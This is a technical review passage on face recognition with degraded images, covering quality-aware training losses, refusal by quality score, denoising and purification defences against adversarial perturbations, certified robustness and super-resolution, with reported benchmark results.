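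Saadabadi and colleagues note that scores on TinyFace and IJB-S are about 30 points below those on LFW. Part of that gap comes from the difficulty of the tasks rather than image quality, because guessing scores 50% on LFW, while TinyFace requires finding the right person in a gallery of more than 150,000 images.

Synthetic tests on LFW leave out many features of real surveillance images, such as side views, hands, hats and misplaced crops. But they control what changes in each image, which natural collections cannot do. TinyFace, for example, does not show what an image would have scored if the camera had been closer.

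### Different people, one cluster

In *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition*, Siqi Deng, Xiong and colleagues blurred or covered photographs of eight celebrities until the faces were unrecognisable. As the images degraded, their embeddings moved away from their own identities and gathered in one common cluster, rather than ending up between several identities as might be expected.

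A larger repeat of the test used 10,000 faces from a training set, 1,000 of them corrupted at random by blur, shrinking, rotation or covering. Software that clusters similar embeddings put the unrecognisable faces in a single cluster more than a hundred times larger than any other. Faces that were poor quality when captured, taken from a detection dataset, also formed such a cluster. Dark, blurred and half-covered faces ended up together, so visual resemblance can't fully explain the grouping. In ten training runs, the cluster appeared early, although the training set contained no unrecognisable faces.

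The effect is large enough to cause false matches. Deng and colleagues give average cosine distances of 0.32 to 0.43, or similarities of 0.57 to 0.68, for clusters from three image sources. Two strangers in a cluster typically score about 0.6 if these distances are between pairs of faces, or about 0.3 to 0.5 on average if they are distances to the cluster's centre. Clean images of two different people usually score near zero.

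Let $u$ be the direction of the cluster's centre, with length 1. Each embedding then splits into a part along $u$ and a remainder at right angles to it, $x_i=p_iu+r_i$, and the similarity of two faces is

$$\cos(x_1,x_2)=p_1p_2+r_1\cdot r_2$$

If both images are so poor that $p_1=p_2=0.8$, the shared part alone adds 0.64 to the score, even if they show different people. If one image is good, the shared part adds almost nothing, because that image's $p$ is close to zero. The cluster therefore causes false matches mainly between two poor images, and missed matches when a poor image is compared with a good one of the same person. This is consistent with Goswami and colleagues' results, which implied that the threshold rises when noise affects both images of a pair.

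Deng and colleagues suspect that the cluster is related to distinguishing many similar things, because they also saw it in networks that recognise pedestrians and clothing. They consider it unrelated to the older finding that poor images produce short embeddings before the network scales them to length 1. The two may be connected, however. Suppose the unscaled embedding is a constant part plus evidence about identity. As the evidence weakens, the embedding gets shorter, and scaling it to length 1 leaves mostly the constant part, which is the same for everyone.

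Nobody has tested this explanation, but one of their experiments fits it. They subtracted the part along $u$ from every embedding, then averaged each person's embeddings as usual. On IJB-C, the share of genuine comparisons wrongly rejected at a false match rate of one in 100,000 fell from 11.40% to 6.44%.

Chai and colleagues looked for the cluster of unrecognisable faces in TinyFace. They computed its centre from faces that a detector had found in pedestrian footage, then measured how far each TinyFace embedding lay from it. The distribution of distances had two peaks. People also find the faces in the nearer peak hard to recognise.

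They then trained a recogniser to move such faces away from the centre. For each training image they computed an index:

$$\xi=d_{U}\,\frac{d_N}{d_P}$$

Here $d_U$ is the cosine distance from the cluster's centre, $d_N$ the distance from the nearest wrong identity, and $d_P$ the distance from the right one. The index is high for a face that is easy to identify. A small extra layer learns to predict the index from the image, and an added loss penalises images whose index is too low.

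The gains on SurvFace were largest at strict thresholds. At a false match rate of 30%, the method's genuine accept rate was 90.2%, compared with 87.4% for a fine-tuned AdaFace. At a false match rate of 0.1%, it was 48.5%, compared with 40.1%. This would be expected if the method removes high-scoring impostor pairs. On TinyFace, with distractors, the method gained 1.7 points. Chai and colleagues report no scores on good photographs, so whether the method reduces accuracy on them is unknown.

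### Training for poor quality

A loss with a margin gives the most weight to images that the network gets wrong. This helps when the image is sharp, but a face too blurred to identify can only teach the network to rely on something irrelevant, such as the background. *AdaFace* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2022) therefore adjusts the margin according to image quality, which it estimates from the length of the embedding before scaling. Training concentrates on hard examples when the embedding is long and gives them less weight when it is short.

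In Saadabadi and colleagues' comparison on one large training set, AdaFace scored 72.02% on TinyFace and ArcFace scored 71.11%. On IJB-C, at one false match in 100,000, they were almost level at 95.34% and 95.43%. AdaFace had no advantage on TinyFace in two other comparisons where researchers trained every loss the same way. Dilaver and Riggan got 59.95% with AdaFace and 60.03% with ArcFace, and Chai and colleagues got 70.36% and 70.33%. The original AdaFace recipe also included artificially shrunken and cropped training images, which may account for some of its reputation.

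Embedding length may also be a weak signal of image quality. On 1,000 training photographs, Dilaver and Riggan found a correlation of only about 0.10 between length and the score from SER-FIQ, which estimates quality from how much the embedding changes when parts of the network are randomly switched off. But SER-FIQ is itself an estimate, and a set of mostly good photographs varies little in quality, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

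ARoFace (Saadabadi et al.) trains a face recognition network to handle misaligned faces, using the min-max scheme of adversarial training. The inner search looks for a misalignment that raises the loss, changing only four numbers per image (one for rotation, one for scale and two for shifts) instead of thousands of pixel values. It starts from a small random transformation and follows the gradient, while keeping the five facial landmarks from moving further than a set limit. The network then trains on both the original and the misaligned face.

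With ArcFace as the loss, this raised the TinyFace score from 63.81% to 67.54% and the IJB-C accept rate at one false match in 100,000 from 95.31% to 95.69%. Random misalignment also helped on TinyFace but sharply lowered accuracy on IJB-C and on IJB-B, an earlier and smaller set. On deliberately misaligned IJB-C faces, the ArcFace model improved only from 16.17% to 28.92% and remained far from robust.

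Of the three kinds of transformation, a change of scale helped most by itself, raising the TinyFace score from 54.47% to 59.70% for a model trained on a smaller set of images. Scaling a face down removes detail, so the gain may come partly from training on low-resolution faces as well as from better tolerance of misalignment.

ARoFace seems to lose little accuracy on good images. In a later comparison in *DArFace* (Gulshad and Aldahlawi, 2025), it scored 0.48 points below ArcFace on AgeDB, which tests pictures taken at different ages, and 0.27 points above it on a test with varied poses. At the strictest setting on IJB-B, adding ARoFace to one AdaFace model lowered the accept rate from 47.49% to 44.76%. Another apparent loss, on IJB-C, is probably a misprint, because three figures for one training set are identical to those for a different one.

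**DArFace** (Gulshad and Aldahlawi) adds local distortions that stretch the area around an eye or the lips like rubber. These are meant to imitate lens distortion, motion blur and compression. The best mix was 75% untouched images, 15% with the whole face moved and 10% with local distortions. An additional loss trains the network to give similar embeddings to the two kinds of altered image.

On TinyFace, DArFace scored 69.39%, against 64.78% for ArcFace and 68.45% for ARoFace with the same training images. The lead over ARoFace is uncertain because Saadabadi and colleagues reported 67.54% for ARoFace on that training set, and the difference between the two ARoFace results is about as large as DArFace's lead. On good photographs, DArFace gained up to 0.48 points over ArcFace on four tests and lost 0.22 on AgeDB. On IJB-B, with an older training set, its accept rate at one false match in 100,000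 was 1.3 points lower.

The choice of training images made a bigger difference than any of these methods. In tests by Saadabadi and colleagues, switching ArcFace's training set from MS1MV3 (about 5 million images) to WebFace4M (about 4 million) raised its TinyFace score from 63.81% to 71.11%. The number of images does not explain the gain, since AdaFace improved by only 0.27 points when they increased its training set from 4 to 12 million images.

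In September 2026, Dilaver and Riggan took a network trained on good images and adapted it to poor ones. They found that continuing to train the whole network on poor images raised its TinyFace score by only 0.30 points, from 74.80% to 75.10%. On a test with side views, that network scored 94.33%, while their centre-aligned method reached 99.07%.

Their method has three parts. The first is a new margin. For each image, they compare the true identity's centre with the five nearest rivals in the set $N$:

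$$p=\frac{e^{\cos\theta_y}}{e^{\cos\theta_y}+\sum_{j\in N}e^{\cos\theta_j}}$$

A low $p$ means that the network can barely tell the person from the rival identities. The method standardises $p$ against recent images and clips the result, $\hat p$, to between −1 and 1. The score for the true identity becomes $s\,(\cos\theta_y-m(1+\hat p))$ with $m=0.4$. The clearest images get a margin of 0.8 and the most ambiguous get none, so images too poor to recognise cannot dominate training.

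The second part is an adapter, a small module with about 200,000 trainable parameters inside a frozen network of 116 million. It lets different patches of the face exchange information, which could help when one part is clearer than another. The third part is a gate. A separate program rates the image quality $q$ from 0 to 1, and the system multiplies the adapter's contribution by $1-q$, so the adapter has little effect on how the network processes a good photograph.

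The adapter raised the TinyFace score from 74.80% to about 76%. On SurvFace, it raised correct identifications from 10.7% to 14.2%, with false matches allowed in 30% of searches for strangers. The gate recovered 0.39 points on the side-view test and 1.03 points on AgeDB. Dilaver and Riggan switched the gate off for TinyFace and SurvFace, where nearly all images are poor.

Adapters trained with ArcFace, CosFace, AdaFace or the new margin scored within 0.05 points of each other on TinyFace, so the new margin contributed little to that result. When Dilaver and Riggan used it to train a network from scratch, the network scored 55.31% on TinyFace, well below the 60.03% with ArcFace. The new margin did better than the other losses on IJB-C at very strict thresholds. Even on SurvFace, the complete method beat the best earlier adapter by less than half a percentage point.

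### Refusing an image

A system can also decline to judge a face when the image is too poor. Deng and colleagues use the distance from the unrecognisable cluster as a quality score, $e=1-p$, where $p$ is again the component of the embedding along $u$. If either image of a pair scores below 0.60, the system answers "unsure". They chose this threshold using TinyFace and tested it on single images from IJB-C, counting every unsure pair as a non-match.

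| False match rate | Genuine pairs rejected, no quality check | With quality check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.14% | 6.73% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17.47% | 11.13% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 45.40% | 18.85% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 69.76% | 38.19% |

The miss rate fell because poor images had produced many of the highest-scoring false matches. Once the check refused those pairs and counted them as non-matches, the system could meet the same false match rate at a lower threshold and accept more of the good genuine pairs. At any given threshold, the check can only add misses, because refusing a pair cannot turn a missed genuine pair into a match. The drop is the most direct evidence here that face recognition can mistake poor images of different people for each other.

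The check can have refused at most 6.73% of genuine pairs, because each refused genuine pair counts as a rejection in every row of the table. However, IJB-C is a mixed collection, and the check could refuse a far larger share at the same limit on footage from a distant camera.

The results depended on the quality score. SER-FIQ reduced the rejections at one in 100,000 to 20.23%, almost as much as the cluster distance did. FaceQnet, a network trained to rate face images, changed none of the figures.

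Researchers usually show the trade-off as an error-versus-reject curve. They discard the worst-scoring images a few percent at a time and measure the false non-match rate on the rest after each step. A useful quality score makes the curve fall quickly. Chai and colleagues drew such curves for TinyFace with 20,888 genuine and 50,000 impostor pairs, and the error fell gradually as they used their index to discard more images. At the strictest false match rate they mention, one in 10,000, only five impostor pairs determine the threshold, so small differences between methods at that rate mean little.

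These curves can make refusal look better than it is for the people being matched. Suppose a system misses 100 of 1,000 genuine pairs. If it refuses the 100 lowest-quality pairs, 60 of which it would have missed, the error rate falls from 10% to 4.4% on the remaining 900, but 140 people now go without a correct match instead of 100. Refusal is worthwhile if they can try again with a better picture, or if a false match would be much worse than no answer.

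A system with several images of the same person can use the poor ones but give them less weight. Deng and colleagues averaged the embeddings of each set of IJB-C images, weighting each one by the square of its quality score. At a false match rate of one in 100,000, the system rejected 11.40% of genuine comparisons with equal weights and 6.27% with quality weights. Keeping only the best tenth of the images in each set raised the rejection rate to 20.25%, so the poorer images still held useful information.

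A fixed quality limit could also reject some groups of people more often than others, even if the recogniser is equally accurate on the faces it accepts. Deng and colleagues point out that skin varies in how it reflects light, that cameras may be poorly calibrated for some skin, and that clothing and make-up can hide features.

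## Denoisers as a defence

A system can reject a noisy face image or try to clean it first. A denoiser estimates the clean image from the noisy one and passes it to an unchanged recogniser. This suits operators who buy their recogniser from another company and cannot retrain it. Researchers have tried denoisers on both random noise and computed perturbations, but a denoiser that works against one may do little against the other.

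### What a denoiser learns

To train a denoiser $D$, a developer adds noise to a clean image $x$ to get a noisy image $y$, and adjusts $D$ to reduce the average squared error, $\mathbb{E}\|D(y)-x\|^2$. Many different clean images could have produced the same $y$. If $m$ is their average, weighted by how probable each one is, then for any output $c$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|x-c\|^2\,\big|\,y\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\|x-m\|^2\,\big|\,y\big]+\|m-c\|^2$$

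The output affects only the last term, which is zero when $c=m$. The denoiser that minimises squared error therefore returns the average of all the clean images that fit the noisy one.

For example, suppose noise hides whether someone has a mole on one cheek, and a pixel there has a 30% chance of being dark (0.2) and a 70% chance of being plain skin (0.8). The denoiser output with the lowest expected squared error is 0.62, although neither possible face has that value. Its expected squared error is 0.076, compared with 0.108 for an output of 0.8. The result is a faint smudge where there should be either a mole or plain skin. Across a whole face, this averaging smooths away skin texture and unusual features, which may be what distinguishes the person from others.

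Squared error also weights every pixel equally, whereas a recogniser is more sensitive to some pixels than to others. Two denoising errors of length 3.5 have the same squared error but can affect the similarity score very differently. With the invented gradient used earlier, an error pointing against the gradient lowers the score by 0.35, while one in a random direction typically changes it by only 0.002.

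A developer can instead compare embeddings, with a loss such as $1-\cos(f(D(y)),f(x))$, where $f$ is a recogniser that stays fixed during training. This penalises errors that change $f$'s embedding. However, the denoiser can also reduce this loss by adding patterns that only $f$ responds to, which may not help a different recogniser. Combining pixel and embedding losses limits this problem.

Ren and colleagues measured how much a denoiser can harm face recognition when there is no noise to remove. They trained a denoising autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, on faces with Gaussian noise of 4% of the image's length, presumably with a pixel loss. When they passed clean LFW photographs through it before ArcFace, the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common, rose from 0.44% to 2.18%. The autoencoder's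 output was greyscale, but the missing colour probably explains little of the increase, since another greyscale filter in the same study raised the EER only to 0.53%.

### Simple filters

Kang and colleagues tested three lightweight filters on their corrupted LFW images: reducing the number of grey levels, random resizing with padding, and JPEG compression. They used the same recogniser with all three, trained with an ordinary classification loss.

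| Images | No filter | Fewer grey levels | Random resizing | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.53% | 99.53% | 99.48% | 99.53% |
| Gaussian noise | 81.77% | 81.74% | 81.34% | 80.61% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 64.73% | 64.83% | 64.27% | 66.48% |
| Low contrast | 89.92% | 90.92% | 88.79% | 89.13% |
| All 20 corruptions | 91.17% | 91.19% | 90.71% | 90.93% |

The filters barely helped with noisy images, though they also did almost no harm to clean ones. Rounding to fewer grey levels removes only disturbances smaller than about half the gap between the remaining levels, while even the mildest Gaussian noise in this benchmark has a standard deviation of about 20 grey levels. JPEG compression discards only weak fine detail, and heavy noise produces plenty of strong fine detail. The largest gain for any filter on any corruption was 1.75 points, from JPEG on salt-and-pepper noise.

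These filters come from research on computed perturbations, and none suited the noise well. The usual remedy for salt-and-pepper noise is a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. A lone black or white pixel is rarely the middle value, so it disappears. Kang and colleagues did not include a median filter, so their results are little evidence of how well a filter chosen for a particular kind of noise would work.

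### How much of a perturbation has to go

Computed perturbations are much smaller than benchmark noise, which might make them easier to remove. Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, tested how much of a perturbation a denoiser would have to remove. They computed perturbations for 10,000 ImageNet photographs, deleted part of each one, and added the rest to the clean photograph. This simulates a denoiser that removes part of the perturbation without damaging the image, which no real denoiser can do.

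Niu and colleagues attacked ResNet-152, which classified 79% of clean photographs correctly. A single-step attack limited to changes of 8 grey levels reduced this to 11%. When they deleted a random 80% of the perturbation, accuracy rose only to 17%.

Under the linear approximation, each changed value contributes a little to the total effect, so deleting 80% of them leaves about 20% of the effect, as much as a complete perturbation with a budget of 1.6 grey levels would have. On a smaller set of photographs, the network scored 16.4% at a budget of one grey level and 11% at two, so the score of 17% after the deletion is close to expected.

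Yang and colleagues found that a perturbation budget of about 1.5 grey levels is enough for a typical attack on the face recogniser ArcFace. If that approximation holds, a denoiser could remove 80% of a perturbation with a budget of 8 grey levels and still leave 1.6, which is enough for the attack to succeed.

Smoothing away fine detail is not enough to stop an attack either. Niu and colleagues split each perturbation into a coarse band and three bands of fine detail (horizontal, vertical and diagonal). Under an iterated attack with a budget of 8, deleting any one band left accuracy at 2% or less, while deleting the coarse band and two of the fine bands raised it to 70%. They could delete bands from the perturbation alone because they knew it exactly, but a filter that removed the coarse band from a real image would also remove most of the face.

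### FaceGuard

*FaceGuard* (Deb, Liu and Jain, 2020) presents a defence against dodging. A detector judges whether an image has been attacked, and a purifier cleans the images it flags. A third network, the generator, is used only in training, where it produces the attacks. Developers therefore do not need a ready-made set of attacked faces, which might teach the detector and purifier to handle only known attack methods.

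The generator takes a clean face and a random list of 128 numbers, and returns a perturbation. Its loss rewards perturbations that lower the similarity between the attacked face and the original, as measured by the recogniser FaceNet. Other terms keep the perturbation small, make the result look real, and reward the generator for producing different perturbations of the same face from different random lists. Without this last term, the detector's average accuracy over six attacks was 98.23%, compared with 99.81% for the full method.

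The purifier estimates the perturbation and subtracts it from the image. Leaving out a term that rewards outputs the detector accepts as real, its loss is

$$-10\cos\big(f(x),f(x_{pur})\big)+\|x_{pur}-x\|_1+\|P\|_2$$

Here $f$ is FaceNet, $x$ is the clean face, $x_{pur}$ is the purified face, and $P$ is the pattern that the purifier subtracts. The first term compares embeddings, the second compares pixels, and the third penalises large changes.

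Deb and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.52 between the generator's perturbations and the patterns that the purifier subtracted. Subtracting a pattern with that similarity leaves at least 85% of the perturbation's length in the image, however the pattern is scaled. Most purified faces nevertheless matched the right person again. The purifier apparently learns to cancel the part of the perturbation that affects the embedding and leaves much of the rest. A pixel loss alone would not encourage this.

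FaceGuard was trained on CASIA-WebFace, a set of about 494,000 photographs, and tested on 9,164 LFW photographs of 1,680 people. The recogniser in the test was ArcFace, which had not been used to train FaceGuard, so the test helps check whether a purifier trained through one recogniser helps another. ArcFace's threshold was set for a false match rate of 0.1% on clean images. The table gives the share of genuine pairs that ArcFace accepted under each attack without a defence, and the number of attacked images that FaceGuard's detector missed.

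| Attack | What it changes | Genuine pairs accepted | Missed, out of 9,164 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Every pixel, in one step | 26.23% | 0 |
| PGD | Every pixel, in many steps | 4.91% | 0 |
| DeepFool | Pixels, towards the nearest boundary | 36.18% | 0 |
| AdvFaces | Mainly eyes, nose and mouth | 0.17% | 2 |
| GFLM | The shape of the face, by warping | 68.03% | 44 |
| SemanticAdv | Facial attributes | 70.05% | 0 |

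Across all six attacks, FaceGuard raised the genuine accept rate from 34.27% to 77.46%. The best of five other purifiers, NRP, reached 61.44%. With FaceGuard, the false non-match rate under attack is still 22.54%, more than a hundred times the rate on clean images.

The accept rate on clean pairs fell from 99.82% to 99.81%. However, the detector wrongly sent only 28 of the 9,164 clean images to the purifier, and the rest went straight to the recogniser. The small drop therefore does not show that the purifier preserves identity in clean images. The other purifiers lowered the clean accept rate to between 93.71% and 97.54%, most likely because they processed every image.

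The detector performed better than the purifier, and for some uses it would be enough. A border gate can send anyone whose image looks tampered with to an officer, without trying to repair the image. Purification is more valuable when the operator has to identify the person from that one image. It is unclear how the detector handles ordinary poor-quality images. Its few false alarms tended to be faces in extreme poses, and Deb and colleagues report no test on faces with random noise.

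Their comparison with adversarial training is less convincing. Four recognisers trained to resist attacks accepted only 11% to 18% of genuine pairs under attack, fewer than the undefended recogniser did. Yang and colleagues found large gains from such training, so these four may have been poorly tuned.

### Perturbation inactivation

Ren and colleagues trained their defence, perturbation inactivation, without any attacked images. They found that noise in some parts of a face barely changes the score, then looked for a more general set of directions in which noise does little harm. The defence projects the whole image onto these directions before recognition.

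The starting point is principal component analysis (PCA), which describes each face as an average face plus a weighted sum of fixed patterns called eigenvectors. The first eigenvector captures the largest variation between faces in a collection, the second the largest remaining variation, and so on. Ren and colleagues computed the eigenvectors from 5,000 LFW photographs that were not in the test pairs. If the columns of a matrix $B$ hold the chosen eigenvectors and $x_m$ is the average face, the projection is

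$$\hat x=BB^{\top}(x-x_m)+x_m$$

Anything in the image that the chosen eigenvectors cannot describe disappears, including that part of a perturbation.

The difficulty is choosing how many eigenvectors the projection should keep. Keeping the top 200 blocked much of the perturbation but raised the clean EER from 0.44% to 9.06%. Keeping 2,000 gave a clean EER of 0.53% but let almost the whole attack through.

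Perturbation inactivation therefore chooses a different set for each image. An agent, which is a neural network, looks at the face and gives each of the top 2,500 eigenvectors a probability. The system then makes a random draw for each one to decide whether to keep it. During training, the agent sees a noisy image $x_n$ and receives the reward

$$r=-\|\hat x_n-x\|-\lambda k$$

where $\hat x_n$ is the projected noisy image, $x$ the clean one, $k$ the number of eigenvectors kept, and $\lambda=0.015$. The reward is higher for an accurate reconstruction from few eigenvectors. A keep-or-drop decision has no gradient, so Ren and colleagues used reinforcement learning. The system tries several selections, and training makes those that earn more than the batch average more probable.

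The training noise is Gaussian, and the reward measures pixel error without using a recogniser. The clean EER rose to 1.95%, more than four times the undefended rate. It rose much more, from 3.29% to 20.28%, on a test that pairs frontal photographs with side views, when the eigenvectors came from LFW, where side views are rare. An operator would need eigenvectors from pictures like those the system will receive. Ren and colleagues also tested the defence on MegaFace, a larger collection.

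Because the projection happens before recognition, it can protect a service whose internal workings are secret. Ren and colleagues took a version of LFW that already contained perturbations, cleaned it, and sent it to the services of Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu and Face++. The defence lowered the services' EERs from between 28% and 32% to between 5.8% and 10.9%. At a false match rate of 0.1%, Amazon's service accepted 69.0% of genuine pairs, up from 2.9% without the defence, and the other three accepted 40% to 44%. The perturbations were fixed in advance, so the experiment did not test attacks designed to get past the projection.

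### When the attacker knows the defence

The main objection to denoisers as a defence is that they may be vulnerable to adaptive attacks, which an attacker computes with knowledge of the defence. The attacker can apply a gradient method to the denoiser and recogniser as one longer network, searching for a perturbation that still lowers the score after denoising.

Ren and colleagues tested the defence against attackers who did not know of it and attackers who did. They altered one image in each LFW pair by 4% of its length as a vector of pixel values, roughly 5 grey levels per pixel if the values have a root mean square of 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1. The attack lowered the similarity score for genuine pairs and raised it for impostor pairs. The table gives the equal error rate (EER) for each kind of attacker.

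| Defence | Clean | PGD, unaware | PGD, aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44% | 99.71% | 99.71% |
| Top 200 eigenvectors | 9.06% | 22.93% | 93.18% |
| Top 2,000 eigenvectors | 0.53% | 93.45% | 99.03% |
| Denoising autoencoder | 2.18% | 54.07% | 99.09% |
| MagNet | 1.52% | 46.07% | 98.74% |
| HGD | 1.08% | 49.69% | 89.64% |
| Perturbation inactivation | 1.95% | 29.77% | 63.32% |

MagNet rebuilds images with an autoencoder, and HGD is a denoiser guided by a network's internal features. Both roughly halved the EER when the attacker was unaware of them, but achieved little when the attacker knew. The denoising autoencoder even helped a single-step attacker, raising the EER from 41.97% to 75.69%. An EER above 50% is worse than guessing, because attacked impostor pairs tend to score higher than attacked genuine pairs. The autoencoder is itself a neural network, so an attacker can exploit its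 weaknesses as well as the recogniser's.

Perturbation inactivation held up best, but the attack in the table was not the strongest available. With 100 steps, an attacker aware of the defence raised the method's EER from 63.32% to 88.37%, so the table makes the method look much safer than it is. Ren and colleagues ran the longer attack only on their own method, so the table may still rank the defences fairly.

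The projection could never have fully stopped a determined attacker. A greyscale crop has 12,544 values, and the agent can keep up to 2,500 eigenvectors. Fawzi and colleagues proved a scaling under which restricting an attacker to 2,500 random directions would make the shortest successful perturbation only 2.2 times as long, if the decision boundary is flat. The eigenvectors are not random, since they hold the details that distinguish faces, so the real increase could be smaller. It would be larger if the agent kept far fewer eigenvectors.

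Some defences look strong only because they hide the gradient, so the attack fails even though a damaging perturbation exists. Random choices, like those of the agent, can have this effect, so Ren and colleagues ran several checks for it. An iterated attack beat a single-step attack (26.73% against 14.51%), as it should when the gradient is useful. Replacing each random draw with a fixed cutoff while computing the gradient made the attack only slightly stronger. Trying 100,000 random perturbations per pair succeeded on 0.27% of genuine pairs, while a gradient attack of the same size succeeded on 3.10%. These checks and the success of the 100-step attack suggest that the gradient is not badly hidden.

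The defence did much better in two other tests. In the first, the attacker saw only the system's accept-or-reject answers and gradually shrank a perturbation that already worked. After 10,000 steps, a successful dodging perturbation was about 19 times as large as without the defence, though still shrinking. In the second, a patterned sticker on the forehead was meant to make 1,000 people match one target. It succeeded for 74.4% without a defence, 2.4% when the attacker was unaware of the defence, and 7.2% when the attacker knew about it. One sticker had to work for everybody, which is harder than computing a perturbation for each face. The projection could also erase much of a pattern that looks nothing like a forehead.

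Deb and colleagues report no adaptive attack on FaceGuard, but its design gives an informed attacker an obvious route. Images that the detector passes skip the purifier, so the attacker only needs a perturbation that fools both the recogniser and the detector, a small network of four convolutional layers. FaceGuard's generator never learns to do this, because its loss does not reward it for fooling the detector. When Deb and colleagues added that reward, the detector's accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. This result is a good reason to test FaceGuard against an adaptive attack, but it does not prove that a finished detector would be as easy to fool, because the detector in that experiment had failed to learn its task.

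Outside face recognition, Niu and colleagues also report success against an adaptive attack, using a defence that compresses an image's coarse and fine features separately and then reconstructs the image. An attacker with full access, trying to get each photograph classified as a randomly chosen wrong class, succeeded only 3.3% of the time after 50 steps. This is less reassuring because an attack can miss its chosen class and still cause an error. The compression also uses a function that is nearly flat for large inputs, and noise during training pushes most values into the flat part, where the gradient almost vanishes. Checks like those of Ren and colleagues would help show whether the defence removes weaknesses or only hides them.

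### Purification with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a denoiser trained at many noise levels, from faint grain to almost pure noise. Used step by step, it can generate new images. For Gaussian noise, the average clean image has a useful form:

$$\mathbb{E}[x\mid y]=y+\sigma^2\,\nabla\log p_\sigma(y)$$

Here $p_\sigma(y)$ is the probability density of noisy images, and the gradient points towards more probable ones. A denoiser trained on faces therefore also learns which changes make a noisy image more like a face.

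To purify a suspect image, the system adds Gaussian noise and then removes it in many small steps. The added noise is meant to overwhelm the perturbation, and the model then rebuilds a plausible face from what remains. Since each step is small and may include a random draw, the result is one sharp face rather than a blurred average. Sharp details can still be wrong, because the model replaces whatever the noise destroyed with features common in its training faces. Adding more noise removes more of the perturbation, but also more of the detail that identifies the person.

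The noise cannot hide every perturbation. If someone knows both the clean image and the perturbation $\delta$, their best guess about whether a noisy copy contains $\delta$ is wrong with probability $\Phi(-\|\delta\|/2\sigma)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of $z$. A perturbation of 8/255 per value can have a length of 6.1. At that length, the guess is wrong only about once in 900 tries, even at $\sigma=1$, where the standard deviation of the noise equals the difference between black and white. The perturbation is still detectable in the noisy copy, so purification works only if the model removes the perturbation along with the noise. An attacker who has the model can search for a perturbation that the model keeps.

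Testing this defence properly takes a lot of computation, because the tester has to compute the attack's gradient through every denoising step and average it over many random draws. A tester who takes a shortcut may get a poor gradient and conclude that the defence is stronger than it is.

### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that holds against any attack, but only for small perturbations. The system makes many copies of the probe, adds Gaussian noise to each, denoises them, compares each with the enrolled photograph, and accepts or rejects the pair by majority vote.

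Suppose that a fraction $p$ of all possible noisy copies gives the majority answer. After an attacker adds $\delta$ to the probe, the fraction that gives this answer is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

The worst case is a flat boundary with $\delta$ pointing straight at it. The majority cannot change while this value stays above one half, so the decision is safe against every perturbation shorter than

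$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Ford and colleagues used this formula to estimate the distance to the nearest error. For a system that decides by vote, the formula gives a guarantee rather than an estimate, whatever the shape of the decision boundary.

The denoiser is used to make $p$ high. Without it, the recogniser would probably give the wrong answer for many noisy copies, since recognisers in OODFace made many errors at about the noise level in the example below. The guarantee applies to the denoiser and the recogniser as a unit and covers attackers who know every detail of both, so it does not depend on the denoiser itself being secure.

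With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.99$, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. A perturbation with a budget of 8/255 can be more than ten times as long. Covering it at the same $p$ would require noise with a standard deviation of about 2.6, which would obscure almost all of the face.

A certified radius of 0.58 corresponds to a root mean square change of 0.76 grey levels over a colour crop. The strongest attack in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues needed a median of 0.79 to make ArcFace miss a genuine pair. A certificate of this size would therefore rule out many of the smallest attacks on an ordinary recogniser, but would not stop an attacker willing to change the image slightly more.

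Better agreement between the copies does not increase the radius much, because the system can only estimate $p$ from a sample. If 10,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, the system can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of 0.80. Each comparison then takes 10,000 passes through the denoiser and the recogniser.

The guarantee is also only that the decision will not change, so a system can certify a wrong rejection as easily as a correct match. It assumes that the enrolled photograph and the crop stay the same. If the perturbation shifts the face detector's box, the crop may change by far more than the radius.

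## Super-resolution and face restoration before recognition

A denoiser removes noise from an image, while a super-resolution network enlarges a small face and adds detail to it. Face restoration tries to do both for a face degraded by an unknown mixture of noise, blur, shrinking and compression. The results often look far better than the originals, but they are not always easier for a recogniser to match.

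### Many faces fit one small image

Shrinking a crop from 112 by 112 pixels to 14 by 14 replaces each block of 64 pixels with roughly its average. If that average is 120, every pixel in the block may have been 120, or half may have been 90 and half 150. In colour, the small image has 588 values and the crop has 37,632. The crop can therefore change in 37,044 independent directions, 98.4% of the total, without changing the small image.

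Changes in these directions can alter the embedding. Yang and colleagues found that computed changes of about 1.5 grey levels per value are typically enough to make ArcFace fail to match two images of the same person. If the gradient is equally likely to point in any direction, restricting it to these directions shortens it by less than 1%. A recogniser can therefore give different results for two large face images that look alike and shrink to the same small image.

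A super-resolution network has to choose among the high-resolution faces that fit the low-resolution image, using what it learned about faces in training. Developers influence this choice mainly through the loss function. A squared-error loss leads to the average of all the faces that fit, as it does for denoisers, and the average is blurred wherever the faces differ.

An adversarial loss produces sharper results. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real photographs from generated ones, and training rewards the generator for fooling it. The discriminator only checks whether a face looks real, so a sharp picture of the wrong person passes. Developers therefore combine this loss with others. *IQPFR* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2025) adds the pixel difference and a perceptual loss, which compares how an image classifier's inner layers respond to the restored and original images.

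Their network also uses a codebook, a list of features learned from good face photographs. For each part of a poor image, the network predicts which entries would represent that part in a good photograph, and a decoder turns those entries into a face. This keeps the output face-like even when the input is very poor. But if two people's noses lead to the same entries, the network may give both much the same nose.

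A diffusion model guided by the small image returns a random draw from the plausible faces, so a second run gives a slightly different face. The draw is sharp, but its pixels are further from the truth than those of the blurred average. Let $V$ be the expected squared distance between the true face and the average of all the faces that fit. A perfect squared-error network has an expected error of $V$. The average of $n$ independent draws from a perfect diffusion model has an expected error of

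$$V\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

A single draw therefore has twice the error of the blurred average. Averaging two draws reduces the error to $1.5V$, which raises the peak signal-to-noise ratio, the usual decibel measure of image error, by 1.25 decibels.

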